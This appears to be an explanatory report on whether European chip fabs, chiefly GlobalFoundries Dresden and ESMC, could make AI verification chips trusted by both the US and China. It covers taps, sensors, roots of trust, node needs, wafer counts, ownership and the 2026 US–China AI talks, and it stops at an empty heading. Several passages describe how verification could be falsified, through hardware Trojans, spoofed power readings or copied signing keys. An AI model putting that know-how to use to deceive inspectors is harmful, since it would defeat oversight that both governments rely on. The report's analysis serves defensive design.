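# European Chip Fabs as Possible Makers of AI Verification Hardware Trusted by the United States and China

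## What are verification chips, and why might they be made in Europe?

A verification chip monitors AI hardware, or signs or checks records of its use, so that one state can confirm that another is complying with an agreement. The United States and China have no such agreement, but researchers who think the two governments may one day want to limit or monitor advanced AI have begun to work out how each could check on the other. Several of their schemes depend on small chips that both governments would have to trust. Europe is a plausible place to make them because it has working chip factories and is not one of the two rivals, though those factories are less independent of the United States, Taiwan and China than one might expect from their location.

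*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how the checking might work. It is a working paper from RAND, an American research institute, and has not yet been peer reviewed. In the proposed scheme, a state declares which large AI computing clusters it has and what it runs on them, and an inspector (the other government or a third party) tests the declarations. The rule being checked might, for example, require developers to measure how much a new model would help someone build weapons of mass destruction before they release it widely. The inspector has to confirm that the declared work happened as described and met the rule, and that no large undeclared work took place, where "large" means thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. The inspected side must not have to hand over its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained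 model.

The paper describes six layers of checking. Three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence work. The other three rely on hardware, which includes verification chips.

### What the chips do

A network tap copies or samples the data passing between AI chips or servers. Developers train a large model by splitting the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, so this traffic reveals a lot about what a cluster is doing. Baker and colleagues estimate that a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds at these data rates, so it would have to store random samples or process the traffic as it passes. The inspector would then compare the samples with the declared workload, using computers that both sides have secured. Nobody has yet worked out how to show from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program, and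 the paper lists this as an open problem. Encryption between the chips makes it harder, because the analysing computers would need the keys.

Analog sensors measure a cluster from the outside, through its power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. The readings mean little by themselves, so the sensors need trusted processors to test whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. Signs of cheating could include declared jobs that run more slowly than they should, power use that the declared jobs do not explain, or a power trace of the wrong shape. The processors could also re-run random segments of a declared training run to check whether they reproduce the claimed results. Technicians can fit sensors to AI chips already in service, but the sensors are imprecise, and a small undeclared workload could go undetected within the margin of error.

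A root of trust is a small security circuit that holds secret keys and confirms that a device runs approved software. An AI chip with a good root of trust could sign certificates recording which model and data produced a given result. Baker and colleagues treat this circuit as part of the AI chip. Putting it there gives the clearest view of the computation, but makes the check's security depend on a product that companies design for speed and hurry to market. Such circuits have a poor security record. In one of the paper's examples, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module in 2020.

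Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a guarantee processor, a security chip that accompanies an AI chip and produces verifiable claims about what the AI chip has done and will do. Depending on what the parties agree, it could only report, or it could refuse work that breaks the rules. Baker and colleagues discuss recent versions of this idea together with network taps, since the processor can monitor traffic in and out of the AI chip, so these types of device overlap. For a European manufacturer, it matters more whether a device is built into the AI chip or separate from it. A tap, a sensor or a separate guarantee processor can be made elsewhere, whereas a root of trust inside an AI chip is made on the same production line as the rest of that chip.

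AI chips, or accelerators, are the large processors that train and run models, and Nvidia's are the best known. Most of the leading ones are made by TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. No chip factory, or fab, in Europe makes them. Process nodes are generations of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser and usually faster circuits. Leading accelerators are made at nodes of about 5 nm and below, whereas the European fabs most relevant here use or plan to use nodes of 12 nm and above. Most verification chips do far less computing than an accelerator and could probably be made at those older nodes. A tap placed right beside the accelerator, where the traffic is heaviest, might be an exception.

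### Who distrusts whom

If American inspectors wanted network taps in a Chinese data centre, Beijing would have to admit devices that read some of the most valuable traffic in the country. Baker and colleagues warn that, without strong precautions, such devices could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. A doctored tap might leak model weights, or disrupt the cluster on a signal from outside. They therefore suggest keeping the devices off the internet, which would also prevent anyone from sending a command to many of them at once. A guarantee processor could do more harm, because it may be able to stop an AI chip from working. Aarne and Petrie note that a deliberate flaw in its licensing mechanism could let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

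Washington would have the opposite worry, because the taps would sit in a building that China controls and might come from a supplier that China can influence. If a sensor shows normal power use while the cluster trains a forbidden model, or if someone has copied the key that signs the certificates, the inspection is arguably worse than none, since the United States would be relying on it when holding back its own AI work. Aarne and Petrie list interference with manufacturing among the ways to falsify verification. Large-scale illicit training would require corrupting a great many chips, but one compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model from the monitored system.

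Under a mutual agreement both countries inspect and both submit to inspection, so each government would have both fears at the same time.

Either fear can involve the manufacturer. A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip, made during design or manufacture. Baker and colleagues list untrusted designers and manufacturers among the inherent obstacles to verification by chip, especially between the United States and China. One of their interviewees, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said that a change to the mask, the stencil that prints a chip's pattern, normally requires several sign-offs and that many people in the company would notice it. That should help against a lone saboteur, but much less against a government that has the company's management on its side.

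### Why a third country

A fab in a third country is one partial answer, because neither rival would control manufacturing and each could send its own people to watch it. But a fab makes the design it receives, so any weakness in the design will end up in the chip even if the fab follows the design exactly. Aarne and Petrie recall the speculation that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards. They think a sufficiently suspicious state might accept only a design that the parties had developed together from scratch. The host country would also have its own intelligence service and allies.

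There are other ways to arrange production:

- Each side could make its own chips, which is simple to organise but leaves every device under suspicion from whichever government did not make it.
- Both sides could make redundant parts, so that every signal passes through one processor from each bloc and the device locks if the two disagree.
- An international body could own the fab, which would give neither rival control of the plant but would probably take years to build and staff.

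Aarne and Petrie call for a body that oversees production at the fab, which is a lighter arrangement than international ownership. They expect this body to begin with an interim standard based on existing technology. A fab that is already running in a country both sides can tolerate would suit this approach.

### The case for Europe, and the first objection

No published study appears to compare European fabs for this purpose, so the case for Europe is largely inference. European companies have decades of experience with the security chips in passports and bank cards, whose function is related to that of a root of trust. European AI developers have much less computing power than American or Chinese ones, so a European host would have less reason to cheat for its own benefit. Europe also has some experience hosting international verification bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency,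 which inspects nuclear sites, is based in Vienna, and the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons is based in The Hague.

Five candidates stand out. GlobalFoundries Dresden is the German fab of an American foundry and makes chips at nodes down to 22 nm. TSMC is building the ESMC fab, also in Dresden, with three European partners, for nodes down to 12 nm. Infineon, near Munich, is an integrated manufacturer, meaning it designs chips and makes them mainly in its own fabs. It has an established business in security chips. X-FAB, a foundry based in Belgium with several fabs in Germany, specialises in analog and sensor chips. IHP, a publicly funded research institute in Frankfurt (Oder), runs a small production line. It has published the design files for one of its processes, so anyone can inspect them.

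Even these few fabs have ties that could make China or the United States distrust them. China will notice that one of the Dresden fabs belongs to an American company and that the other will belong mostly to a Taiwanese one. Infineon sells a lot in China, which the United States will notice. A Chinese company, Wingtech, has also bought a European chipmaker, the Dutch firm Nexperia, which has a fab in Hamburg. All of these fabs depend on equipment and software from American suppliers.

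The objection is serious, but it combines two dangers that should be considered separately. A government with leverage over a company can delay or stop production by threatening its supplies, sales or licences. It is much harder to insert a Trojan into a chip while inspectors from both sides watch the production line. A European fab could be quite exposed to pressure and still make chips without Trojans, at least until the pressure worked.

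### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 ended with an agreement to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan. It said only that it respected the American wording of the name, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Days later, a ministry spokesman called for the United Nations to be the main channel for global AI governance, with the bilateral dialogue alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Beijing might therefore prefer a UN body to oversee a verification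 fab, though it has not addressed the question.

The agenda is modest. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue as a place to share testing methods and set up a direct alert for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue convened that month as planned, but Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The written statements released after the talks do not include that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has said how anyone would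 check it. Trump's own position is also unclear. He has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, but after Shenzhen he said that both he and Xi want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

Competition over chips continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described slow progress on a military memorandum about preventing accidents, which requires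 much less of either side than monitoring devices in its data centres would.

Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the two governments to set up a way to notify each other of incidents, but no comprehensive governance of AI for now. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. No government appears to have proposed making verification chips in Europe, and neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly put any monitoring hardware on the dialogue's agenda.

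## What would a host fab have to make, and how many chips?

A host fab, which would make verification chips for both sides, would probably have to produce several kinds of chip with different needs. A chip that signs records needs secure memory but very little speed, while one that reads the traffic between AI servers needs extremely fast inputs, which old production lines cannot provide. The number of chips should be a smaller problem, because ten million small chips are only a few days' output for a large modern fab.

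### Chips that hold keys

The best existing model for a separate root of trust is OpenTitan, an open-source security chip that Google has spent seven years developing with partners such as lowRISC, a British non-profit. Google announced in March 2026 that the chip was shipping in Chromebook laptops (*OpenTitan shipping in production*). The Taiwanese chip company Nuvoton makes this first version.

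The design, called Earl Grey, is slow by modern standards. Its processor runs at 100 MHz, according to OpenTitan's datasheet. When the chip powers up, the processor runs a short program that the fab has built permanently into the silicon. That program checks the signature on the next program, a boot loader in flash memory, as OpenTitan's specification explains, and everything that runs later depends on this first check.

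The chip has to keep its keys when the power is cut, so it needs non-volatile memory. This memory should be on the same piece of silicon as the processor, since an attacker can probe the wires to a separate memory chip. The fab has to add production steps to a basic logic process to make it, and flash becomes very hard to combine with logic below about 28 nm. Earl Grey's node does not appear to be public, but its use of flash suggests 28 nm or older. A second generation, still in development, replaces the flash with 2 MiB of resistive RAM, which stores data as changes in electrical resistance. OpenTitan lists support for newer manufacturing processes as a reason for the change.

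A fab with neither kind of memory could use a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a key from tiny accidental differences between chips. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) warn that an attacker might still read the key while the chip is regenerating it. They also want a guarantee processor to store months of logs. Most of that data could go in an ordinary external memory chip if the secure chip keeps enough information to detect changes to the data.

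A fab could make a root of trust with quite old technology, such as a 130 nm process. The second-generation OpenTitan design has 286 KiB of working memory, or about 2.3 million bits. A typical memory cell covers about 0.12 µm² at 22 to 28 nm and about 2 µm² at 130 nm, so moving to 130 nm would increase the memory's area from roughly 0.3 mm² to nearly 5 mm². The logic would grow too, but the whole chip should still be a manageable size. Circuits made at 130 nm can run at 100 MHz.

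Such a chip could not monitor a cluster by itself. The fastest port in the second-generation design has four data wires running at 48 MHz, so it carries about 24 megabytes per second. A link between AI servers carries about 4,000 times as much. Another chip would have to read that traffic, and the root of trust could then sign a statement about it.

### Sensors

Analog sensors are the least demanding devices for a fab to make. Baker and colleagues suggest that a few standard electricity meters might measure the power draw of a whole data centre. Measuring each accelerator precisely could mean inserting thousands of parts, one between each chip and its power supply. This finer measurement leaves less room for hidden work, because nobody has to estimate and subtract the power used by fans, network equipment and other processors.

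A sensor chip would contain an amplifier, a converter that turns the signal into numbers, and a small processor to sign the results. Analog circuits gain little from smaller transistors and often need higher voltages than a modern logic process tolerates, so nodes of 130 or 180 nm suit them well. If the converter took a million 16-bit readings a second, it would produce 2 megabytes per second, which a processor like OpenTitan's could easily handle.

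The other verification chips also need some analog circuits to detect tampering. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure with a fine conducting mesh in its walls. A circuit inside measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts through. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, unusual temperatures and glitches, which are brief disturbances in the supply voltage that can make a processor skip a security check. The mesh circuit and sensors must keep running on a battery after someone disconnects the power, so the fab's process must waste little power in standby. Earl Grey can already keep its analog sensors on while most of the chip sleeps.

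The enclosure is a separate product from the processor. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the proposal, calls for all parties to monitor the supply chains for both. A host country would therefore need a trusted enclosure maker, or at least a trusted place to assemble the parts.

### Chips that read the traffic

Network taps and guarantee processors are much harder to make, and the difficulty depends on where they sit. Baker and colleagues put the traffic on server links at about 100 gigabytes per second (GB/s), and the equipment there is modular, with fairly open specifications. Individual accelerators exchange data at terabytes per second. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's H100 moves 900 GB/s over its proprietary links to other accelerators and about 3,000 GB/s to and from its own memory. The memory shares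 a package with the processor, so a tap on that connection would require Nvidia and its manufacturers to redesign the product. A server-level tap avoids this, but it does not capture data sent between accelerators in the same server.

Suppose a chip from an older fab runs at 500 MHz and has to encrypt everything that passes through it. At 100 GB/s, it must take in 200 bytes every clock cycle. The standard cipher, AES, works on blocks of 16 bytes, so the chip needs about 13 cipher engines running in parallel. At 3,000 GB/s, it would need 375. The common mode of AES that Petrie and Aarne discuss treats each block separately, so designers can compensate for slow transistors by adding engines. This is practical for a server link but very expensive for an accelerator's memory.

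The chip must also be able to receive data at the link's full speed. A 100 GB/s link carries 800 gigabits per second, typically over eight lanes of 100 gigabits per second each. Each lane needs a receiver that can detect tens of billions of signal changes a second. Commercial practice suggests that such receivers are feasible at 12 to 16 nm, though most designers use newer nodes. At 22 to 28 nm, lanes of 25 to 30 gigabits per second are more common, and a chip would need about 32 of them to receive the same data. Nobody appears to have demonstrated a finished tap in either range, so it is still an inference that a European fab could make one.

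A 22 nm design could avoid the problem if a purchased receiver took the full stream and passed on a random 1%, or 1 GB/s. But a rigged receiver could leave out the traffic that would reveal a violation, so both governments would have to trust the receiver too, and it would probably come from a fab in Asia.

A guarantee processor also needs enough computing power to check the AI chip's work. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to double-check one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, although they say that less could be workable. The largest AI processors contain roughly 800 to 1,600 mm² of silicon, so one unit's share is 4 to 8 mm² at the node they are made on. The same logic would take up about five times as much space at 12 nm, or 20 to 40 mm², and nine or ten times as much at 22 nm, or about 40 to 80 mm². Memory, receivers and slower transistors would all increase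 these rough estimates.

Petrie and Aarne favour building the guarantee processor into the network card, which already sits on the path between a server and the rest of the cluster. Buyers can sometimes change the card without changing the accelerator. Amazon, for example, uses its own cards in Nvidia racks. But the card must keep up as networks get faster, and a 12 nm fab might be able to make a fast enough card for one generation but not the next. A device that only monitors from outside that path would need replacing less often.

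The nodes in this table are estimates based on the requirements above.

| Chip | Data it handles | What the fab must offer | Node that would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor chip | A few MB/s | Precise analog circuits, higher voltages | 180 nm or smaller |
| Separate root of trust | Tens of MB/s | Non-volatile memory, tamper sensors | 130 nm or smaller |
| Tap or guarantee processor on a server link | About 100 GB/s | Fast receivers and dense logic; non-volatile memory if it holds keys | 12–16 nm, or 22 nm with a separate receiver |
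| Tap on an individual accelerator | 900–3,000 GB/s | Very dense logic, packaging beside the accelerator | Probably smaller than 12 nm |

### How many wafers

Baker and colleagues think that close monitoring might require one device for every data-centre AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. They cite one estimate that put Nvidia's H100 shipments at 0.5 million in 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2024, and another that put its shipments of all data-centre processors at nearly 4 million in 2023. Sales have grown a great deal since, so the example here uses a round 10 million.

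Suppose that each verification chip measures 25 mm², that the fab uses wafers 300 mm across, as modern fabs do, and that 90% of the chips work. For a wafer of diameter d and a chip of area A, the approximate number of whole chips per wafer is:

N = π(d/2)²/A − πd/√(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. The result is 2,827 minus 133, or about 2,690 chips per wafer, of which about 2,425 work. Ten million working chips therefore take about 4,100 wafers. ESMC plans to process about 40,000 wafers a month, so the order would use about three days of its full output, although each wafer would spend two or three months in the fab.

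The same order would be a much larger job for an older fab. If the chip grows to 100 mm² and the wafers are 200 mm across, each wafer holds about 270 chips. If 80% of those work, each wafer yields about 216 good chips, and the order takes about 46,000 wafers. A production line that starts 10,000 wafers a month would need more than four months, even if it made nothing else.

The chip is larger on an older node because every transistor and wire takes up more room. In the ideal case, area rises with the square of the node's size, so logic that fits in 1 mm² at 22 nm would need about 35 mm² at 130 nm. Real ratios differ because node names no longer match physical dimensions and analog parts barely shrink, but the fourfold growth assumed in this example still favors the older fab. A guarantee processor moved from 22 nm to 130 nm would become impractically large, so the second case describes a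 simpler chip.

The 80% yield is also generous. Larger chips fail more often because each has more area where a defect can occur. If defects were as common as in the first case, a chip with four times the area would have a yield of 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and the order would rise to about 57,000 wafers.

Every million chips would take about 410 wafers in the first case and 4,600 in the second. The number of chips needed depends at least as much on the design of the agreement as on shipments. Baker and colleagues note that one sensor per server rack would be enough if the parties accepted larger errors. With 72 accelerators to a rack, as in one of Nvidia's current systems, 10 million accelerators would need only about 140,000 devices, or fewer than 60 wafers of the smaller chip. Redundant processors from different manufacturers would raise the number. Petrie and Aarne describe a version with three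 per device, which would triple the total to 30 million, though each manufacturer would still make only 10 million. Inspectors would also need spare chips to take apart.

### From design to finished chip

The company that sells a security chip may do only part of the work of making it. lowRISC's *Nuvoton develops OpenTitan-based security chip as next-gen security solution for Chromebooks* says Nuvoton owns fabs for 6-inch wafers, a size the industry mostly uses for very old processes, so the Earl Grey chip probably comes from another company's fab. A European verification chip would also pass through several companies.

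Engineers describe the circuit in a specialised programming language. Design software turns the description into a list of connected components and then into a layout, the geometric pattern that the fab will print. Two of the three main suppliers of this software, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. The third, Siemens EDA, is German-owned but grew out of an American company. Open-source tools have produced working chips at 130 nm but have a much shorter record at 22 nm and below. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an open guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years to design, so design will probably delay the first chips more than wafer production will.

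The layout then goes to a mask shop. A 22 nm chip needs several dozen masks, one for each printing step. One set could print all 4,100 wafers, so the job is small, but any change to a mask would appear in every chip made with it. Dresden has its own mask shop, the Advanced Mask Technology Center (AMTC). As of 2025, GlobalFoundries owned it together with Tekscend, the former photomask business of the Japanese company Toppan. The masks for a Dresden chip could thus be made and used in the city, though the shop making them would be under partly American and partly Japanese ownership.

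After fabrication, another plant cuts up the wafers, attaches electrical contacts and seals each chip in a package. Most of the world's capacity for this is in Asia. Europe's main independent site, near Porto in Portugal, belongs to the American company Amkor. GlobalFoundries and Amkor agreed in 2023 to move some of this work from Dresden to Porto, so a European route from wafer to finished package exists at commercial scale. Using it would involve a second country and another company with an American parent.

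The finished chips must then be tested and given cryptographic identities. According to a certification document for a security chip from Google (2025), the chip leaves its maker already packaged and "pre-personalized", meaning it carries some of its individual data. The document also lists offices, laboratories and a Danish data centre among the sites involved in the chip's life cycle. Anyone who inserted secret keys into the chips could keep copies, so it would be safer for each chip to generate its own secret key and reveal only the matching public key. Petrie and Aarne propose that every party monitoring production publish its own table of public keys, so that outsiders can compare the tables.

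Europe also has laboratories that can attack a finished chip to find its weaknesses. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes how the German institute tested OpenTitan chips before they went into servers and Chromebooks. The designers strengthened the chip in several ways as a result. A hardware flaw found in a finished verification chip could mean new masks and another two or three months in the fab, so the parties would need to test a small first batch before ordering millions.

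## Could GlobalFoundries Dresden or ESMC make the chips?

GlobalFoundries Dresden could probably make sensor chips and roots of trust with the processes it already runs. It could also make a tap for server links, though with compromises. ESMC should eventually suit the faster chips better, but in late 2026 its fab has no production machines. Both companies are foundries, so they routinely make other companies' designs. Neither is under European control, since an Abu Dhabi state fund owns most of GlobalFoundries and TSMC is to hold 70% of ESMC.

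### What GlobalFoundries Dresden can make

The Dresden fab's main output in 2024 was wafers at 22, 28, 40 and 55 nm, according to the audited accounts of GlobalFoundries' German companies (GlobalFoundries, 2025). Its most important process is a 22 nm one called 22FDX, according to heise's *European chips also for defense*. 22FDX uses FD-SOI transistors, which lie flat in a very thin layer of silicon on top of an insulator that blocks most of the current that would otherwise leak out below. Designers can also apply a voltage beneath the insulator to speed up part of the chip or reduce its leakage while it is idle. Low leakage would help tamper sensors that have to keep running on a battery.

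A root of trust could use MRAM, which stores data magnetically, as its non-volatile memory. GlobalFoundries announced in 2020 that 22FDX could include MRAM and that Dresden would make it in volume. The fab's 40 and 55 nm processes are old enough to combine logic with flash. When it announced its current expansion, GlobalFoundries (2025) listed "embedded secure memory" as one focus, but it does not appear to have published what makes the memory secure.

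Moving OpenTitan to Dresden would take some redesign. If engineers chose 22FDX with MRAM, they would have to replace the design's flash or resistive RAM and its control circuits. They would also have to adapt the analog parts, which behave differently in every process. The rest of the design is digital, and software can translate most of it for a new fab.

Taps and guarantee processors are harder to make. At 22 nm, a tap on a server link would need about 32 receivers, or a separate, faster receiver from another fab. A guarantee processor might measure 100 mm². A 300 mm wafer would hold about 640 of them, of which about 420 would work at the defect rate assumed earlier. Ten million working processors would take about 24,000 wafers.

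GlobalFoundries plans a denser process for Dresden, FDX Fusion. The company expects demonstration chips in early 2027 and production in 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Richtfest bei Globalfoundries in Dresden*. This schedule is uncertain because GlobalFoundries wants to develop the process through a European subsidy programme, and the German government has yet to approve its part. The company advertises performance like that of a 7 nm process, but this refers to speed and power use more than size. The density is supposed to be somewhat more than double that of its earlier chips. By the rough estimates used for guarantee processors, doubling the density of a 22 nm process makes it about equal to a 12 nm one and would halve the area of a guarantee processor.

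### How much room the Dresden fab has

The fab can process up to 950,000 wafers a year, depending on the mix of products, according to GlobalFoundries (2026). A company fact sheet, *GF At A Glance* (2026), gives 850,000, possibly for a different mix. At either rate, the 4,100 wafers for ten million small chips would be less than two days' output, and the 24,000 wafers for large guarantee processors would be 2.5 to 3% of a year's output.

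SPRINT, the current expansion, costs €1.1 billion, of which German public aid covers €495 million. GlobalFoundries expects the expansion to raise capacity above one million wafers a year by the end of 2028. The company celebrated the completion of the building's frame in October 2026 and said the work was on schedule. Berliner Zeitung reported that the site's manager, Manfred Horstmann, described SPRINT as the first of four phases that would take Dresden past two million wafers a year by 2040. The later phases depend on further subsidies.

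Spare capacity may still be scarce. GlobalFoundries' chief executive, Tim Breen, said in October 2026 that "the whole industry is in short supply" (Dina, 2026, *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%*). An order for verification chips might therefore briefly delay another customer's wafers, though the company could probably plan around this with a few months' notice. Each wafer takes about three months to pass through some 1,500 production steps, according to heise, so even a small urgent order would take that long.

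The parties would want a test batch first. Foundries often offer "shuttle" runs, in which several customers share a wafer and the cost of its masks. GlobalFoundries plans to offer more of them, according to a brief summary by Particle News, which is weak evidence. Shuttles suit this purpose badly because the masks would also carry other companies' secret designs, and those companies might refuse to let American and Chinese inspectors examine them. A dedicated set of masks would avoid this problem but cost perhaps a few million dollars.

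### What "European processes and data flows" would mean

GlobalFoundries has promised to upgrade the fab to offer "end-to-end European processes and data flows" to customers with strict security requirements, but it has not published a specification. The wording suggests that a customer's data would stay in Europe and that all manufacturing would happen there. According to heise, the company wants to include packaging, for example at Amkor's plant in Portugal. The expansion will also add security and reliability features to the fab's processes, according to eeNews Europe's *EU backs German chip fabs with €623m state aid*.

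Access to the design data may be a greater security risk than access to the wafers. Before a foundry can make masks, its engineers check the customer's layout and adjust millions of shapes so that they will print correctly. In a multinational company, the people and computers that do this can be in several countries. Anyone who can open the files at this stage could look for weaknesses in the chip, and anyone who can edit them could add a hardware Trojan.

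If GlobalFoundries kept the promise in full, both governments would only have to watch the fab and the AMTC mask shop in Dresden, and Amkor's plant near Porto. Production records and test results would also stay in Europe, so staff at the American headquarters could not routinely read them.

The arrangement would not make the fab independent. The fab would still use American machines and design software, and headquarters could still replace its managers or tell them to refuse an order. GlobalFoundries is also designing the service for European customers who want to keep outsiders away from their chips, whereas the United States and China would want access for their own inspectors. Keeping the data in Europe also would not reassure a government that distrusts European intelligence services.

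### How defence work affects neutrality

The European Commission approved the aid for SPRINT partly because the fab will adapt its technology for aerospace, defence and critical infrastructure, according to Evertiq's *EU approves €623 million German aid for two chip fabs* (2025). Most of the chips will probably still go into cars and industrial equipment, but defence work is a stated purpose of the expansion. Beijing could reasonably ask why it should trust a plant that supplies the armed forces of America's allies.

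Defence customers could make the fab better at making verification chips, because they expect it to vet staff, restrict access and account for every wafer. But they could also make inspection harder, because wafers from many customers pass through the same machines. A Chinese inspector following the verification wafers through 1,500 steps would often stand beside defence wafers. The German government might forbid that, and the defence customers might take their orders elsewhere.

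GlobalFoundries could reserve some machines for verification chips or process the chips in separate weeks. The whole order needs only a few days of the fab's capacity, so the lost production might be tolerable. But reserving machines for months while wafers move slowly through every step would cost more than a few days of lost production, and nobody appears to have estimated the price.

### Who controls GlobalFoundries Dresden

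GlobalFoundries has its headquarters in Malta, New York, and trades on the Nasdaq. Mubadala, a sovereign investor for the government of Abu Dhabi, sold 22 million shares in May 2026, reducing its stake from about 77% to about 73% (Mubadala, 2026). The US government's stake is due to rise from 3% to 7%, according to Dina. If the company issues new shares to do this, Mubadala's stake could fall to about 68%, still a large majority.

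Two German partnerships, GlobalFoundries Module One and Module Two, do the manufacturing, and other German companies in the group mostly handle administration. The fab, which employs about 3,000 people in Dresden, is therefore subject to German law, but its parent company is American, and the parent's main owner is an arm of a third government.

Mubadala has enough votes to choose most of GlobalFoundries' board, so Abu Dhabi could probably block an order it disliked. It has no obvious reason to do so here, because the United Arab Emirates has close ties with Washington and extensive trade with China, and an order supported by both would carry little risk for it. But Mubadala's majority does not make GlobalFoundries a neutral company. When Mubadala announced its share sale, it called GlobalFoundries "a leading US semiconductor company". Executives in New York would almost certainly decide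 whether to accept verification work, and they would be unwise to accept it without asking the US government.

GlobalFoundries Dresden has an advantage over a typical branch plant because much of the relevant knowledge is local. The company developed 22FDX largely in Dresden and intends to develop FDX Fusion there too. Inspectors could ask engineers on site about an unusual process step, whereas at ESMC the people who know the answer might be in Taiwan.

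### What ESMC is supposed to make

ESMC will use two generations of TSMC technology, according to NXP (2024), a Dutch chipmaker that part-owns it. The older generation, at 28 and 22 nm, has flat transistors. The newer one, at 16 and 12 nm, has FinFET transistors, in which the current flows through a raised fin. The gate that switches the transistor wraps around three sides of the fin and so controls the current better, which allows smaller and faster circuits. The fab should eventually process 40,000 wafers a month, about half of GlobalFoundries Dresden's current capacity.

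The 16/12 nm line is the main reason to consider ESMC. A tap made there could probably read a server link through eight receivers of its own. A guarantee processor's computing circuits would take up about half the area they do at 22 nm. If the process also offered non-volatile memory, a single chip could read the traffic, check it and sign the result.

ESMC could plausibly offer such memory, but this is unconfirmed. TSMC and Infineon announced in 2022 that they were bringing resistive RAM to 28 nm chips for cars, and TSMC and NXP announced MRAM for 16 nm in 2023. Infineon and NXP each own part of ESMC and will presumably want to use these memories in Dresden. TSMC does not appear to have published a list of what the fab will offer when it opens.

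ESMC's 28/22 nm line could make roots of trust and the digital parts of sensor chips, but for those products it would add little to what GlobalFoundries can already do in Dresden.

### When ESMC could start

Construction began in August 2024, and the company celebrated the completion of the main structure in September 2026. Its president said the project was on schedule and within budget (Focus Taiwan, *Construction of TSMC fab in Germany on track*, 2026). Production machines will not move into the cleanrooms until the second half of 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Richtfest für neue Dresdner ESMC-Mikrochip-Fabrik* (2026), which the agency corrected after ESMC clarified the date. A year earlier, TrendForce's *TSMC Dresden Fab Reportedly Enters Structural Build, Eyes Equipment Move-In in 2H26* (2025) had cited a Taiwanese newspaper's report that machines would begin to arrive in the second half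 of 2026.

The target for starting production is still the end of 2027. Kowalcze (2024), in *TSMC breaks ground on €10 billion factory in Germany*, gave that date when construction began, and 钛媒体's *台积电德国晶圆厂预计2027年底投产*, a brief report from a Chinese technology outlet, gave the same date in late November 2026. If the machines arrive as late as dpa-AFX reports, the company will have at most six months to install them, adjust them and run the first wafers. TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took about a year to go from its first machines to volume production.

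ESMC may well start some production by the end of 2027, but probably not enough to take a new and unusual order. A new fab must show that each process gives consistent results before customers rely on it, and car companies, ESMC's main market, are demanding about this. The first verification chips could realistically come out in late 2028 or 2029, though this is an inference from the schedule because ESMC has not published dates for individual processes.

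### Who would run ESMC

TSMC is to own 70% of ESMC, while Bosch, Infineon and NXP hold 10% each. ESMC is a GmbH, a German private limited company, so owners with a simple majority of votes can normally instruct its managers, but changing its articles takes three quarters of the votes cast. TSMC could therefore accept or refuse an order without its partners' consent, unless a private agreement among the owners gives them a veto. It would need at least one partner's support to change the articles, for example to add permanent rights for inspectors.

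TSMC also supplies the fab's technical knowledge. The fab will use TSMC's processes, and future staff have begun training at TSMC's headquarters in Taiwan, according to dpa-AFX. TU Dresden runs an exchange programme that sends up to 100 students a year from German universities to Taiwan for six months, including practical training at TSMC (TU Dresden, 2026). Over time, this training should create a group of people in Saxony who understand the processes well. But the engineers who developed the processes will stay in Taiwan, and ESMC will probably depend on them for improvements and for help with serious faults.

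TSMC is unlikely to give up operational control of ESMC. In October 2026 it was discussing a separate American chip project with Elon Musk, who wanted his own companies to run the fab. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, insisted that "the fab has got to be run by TSMC", according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*. An international body might be able to place observers at ESMC, but it would probably not be allowed to manage a production line there.

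### How Taiwan's controls would apply

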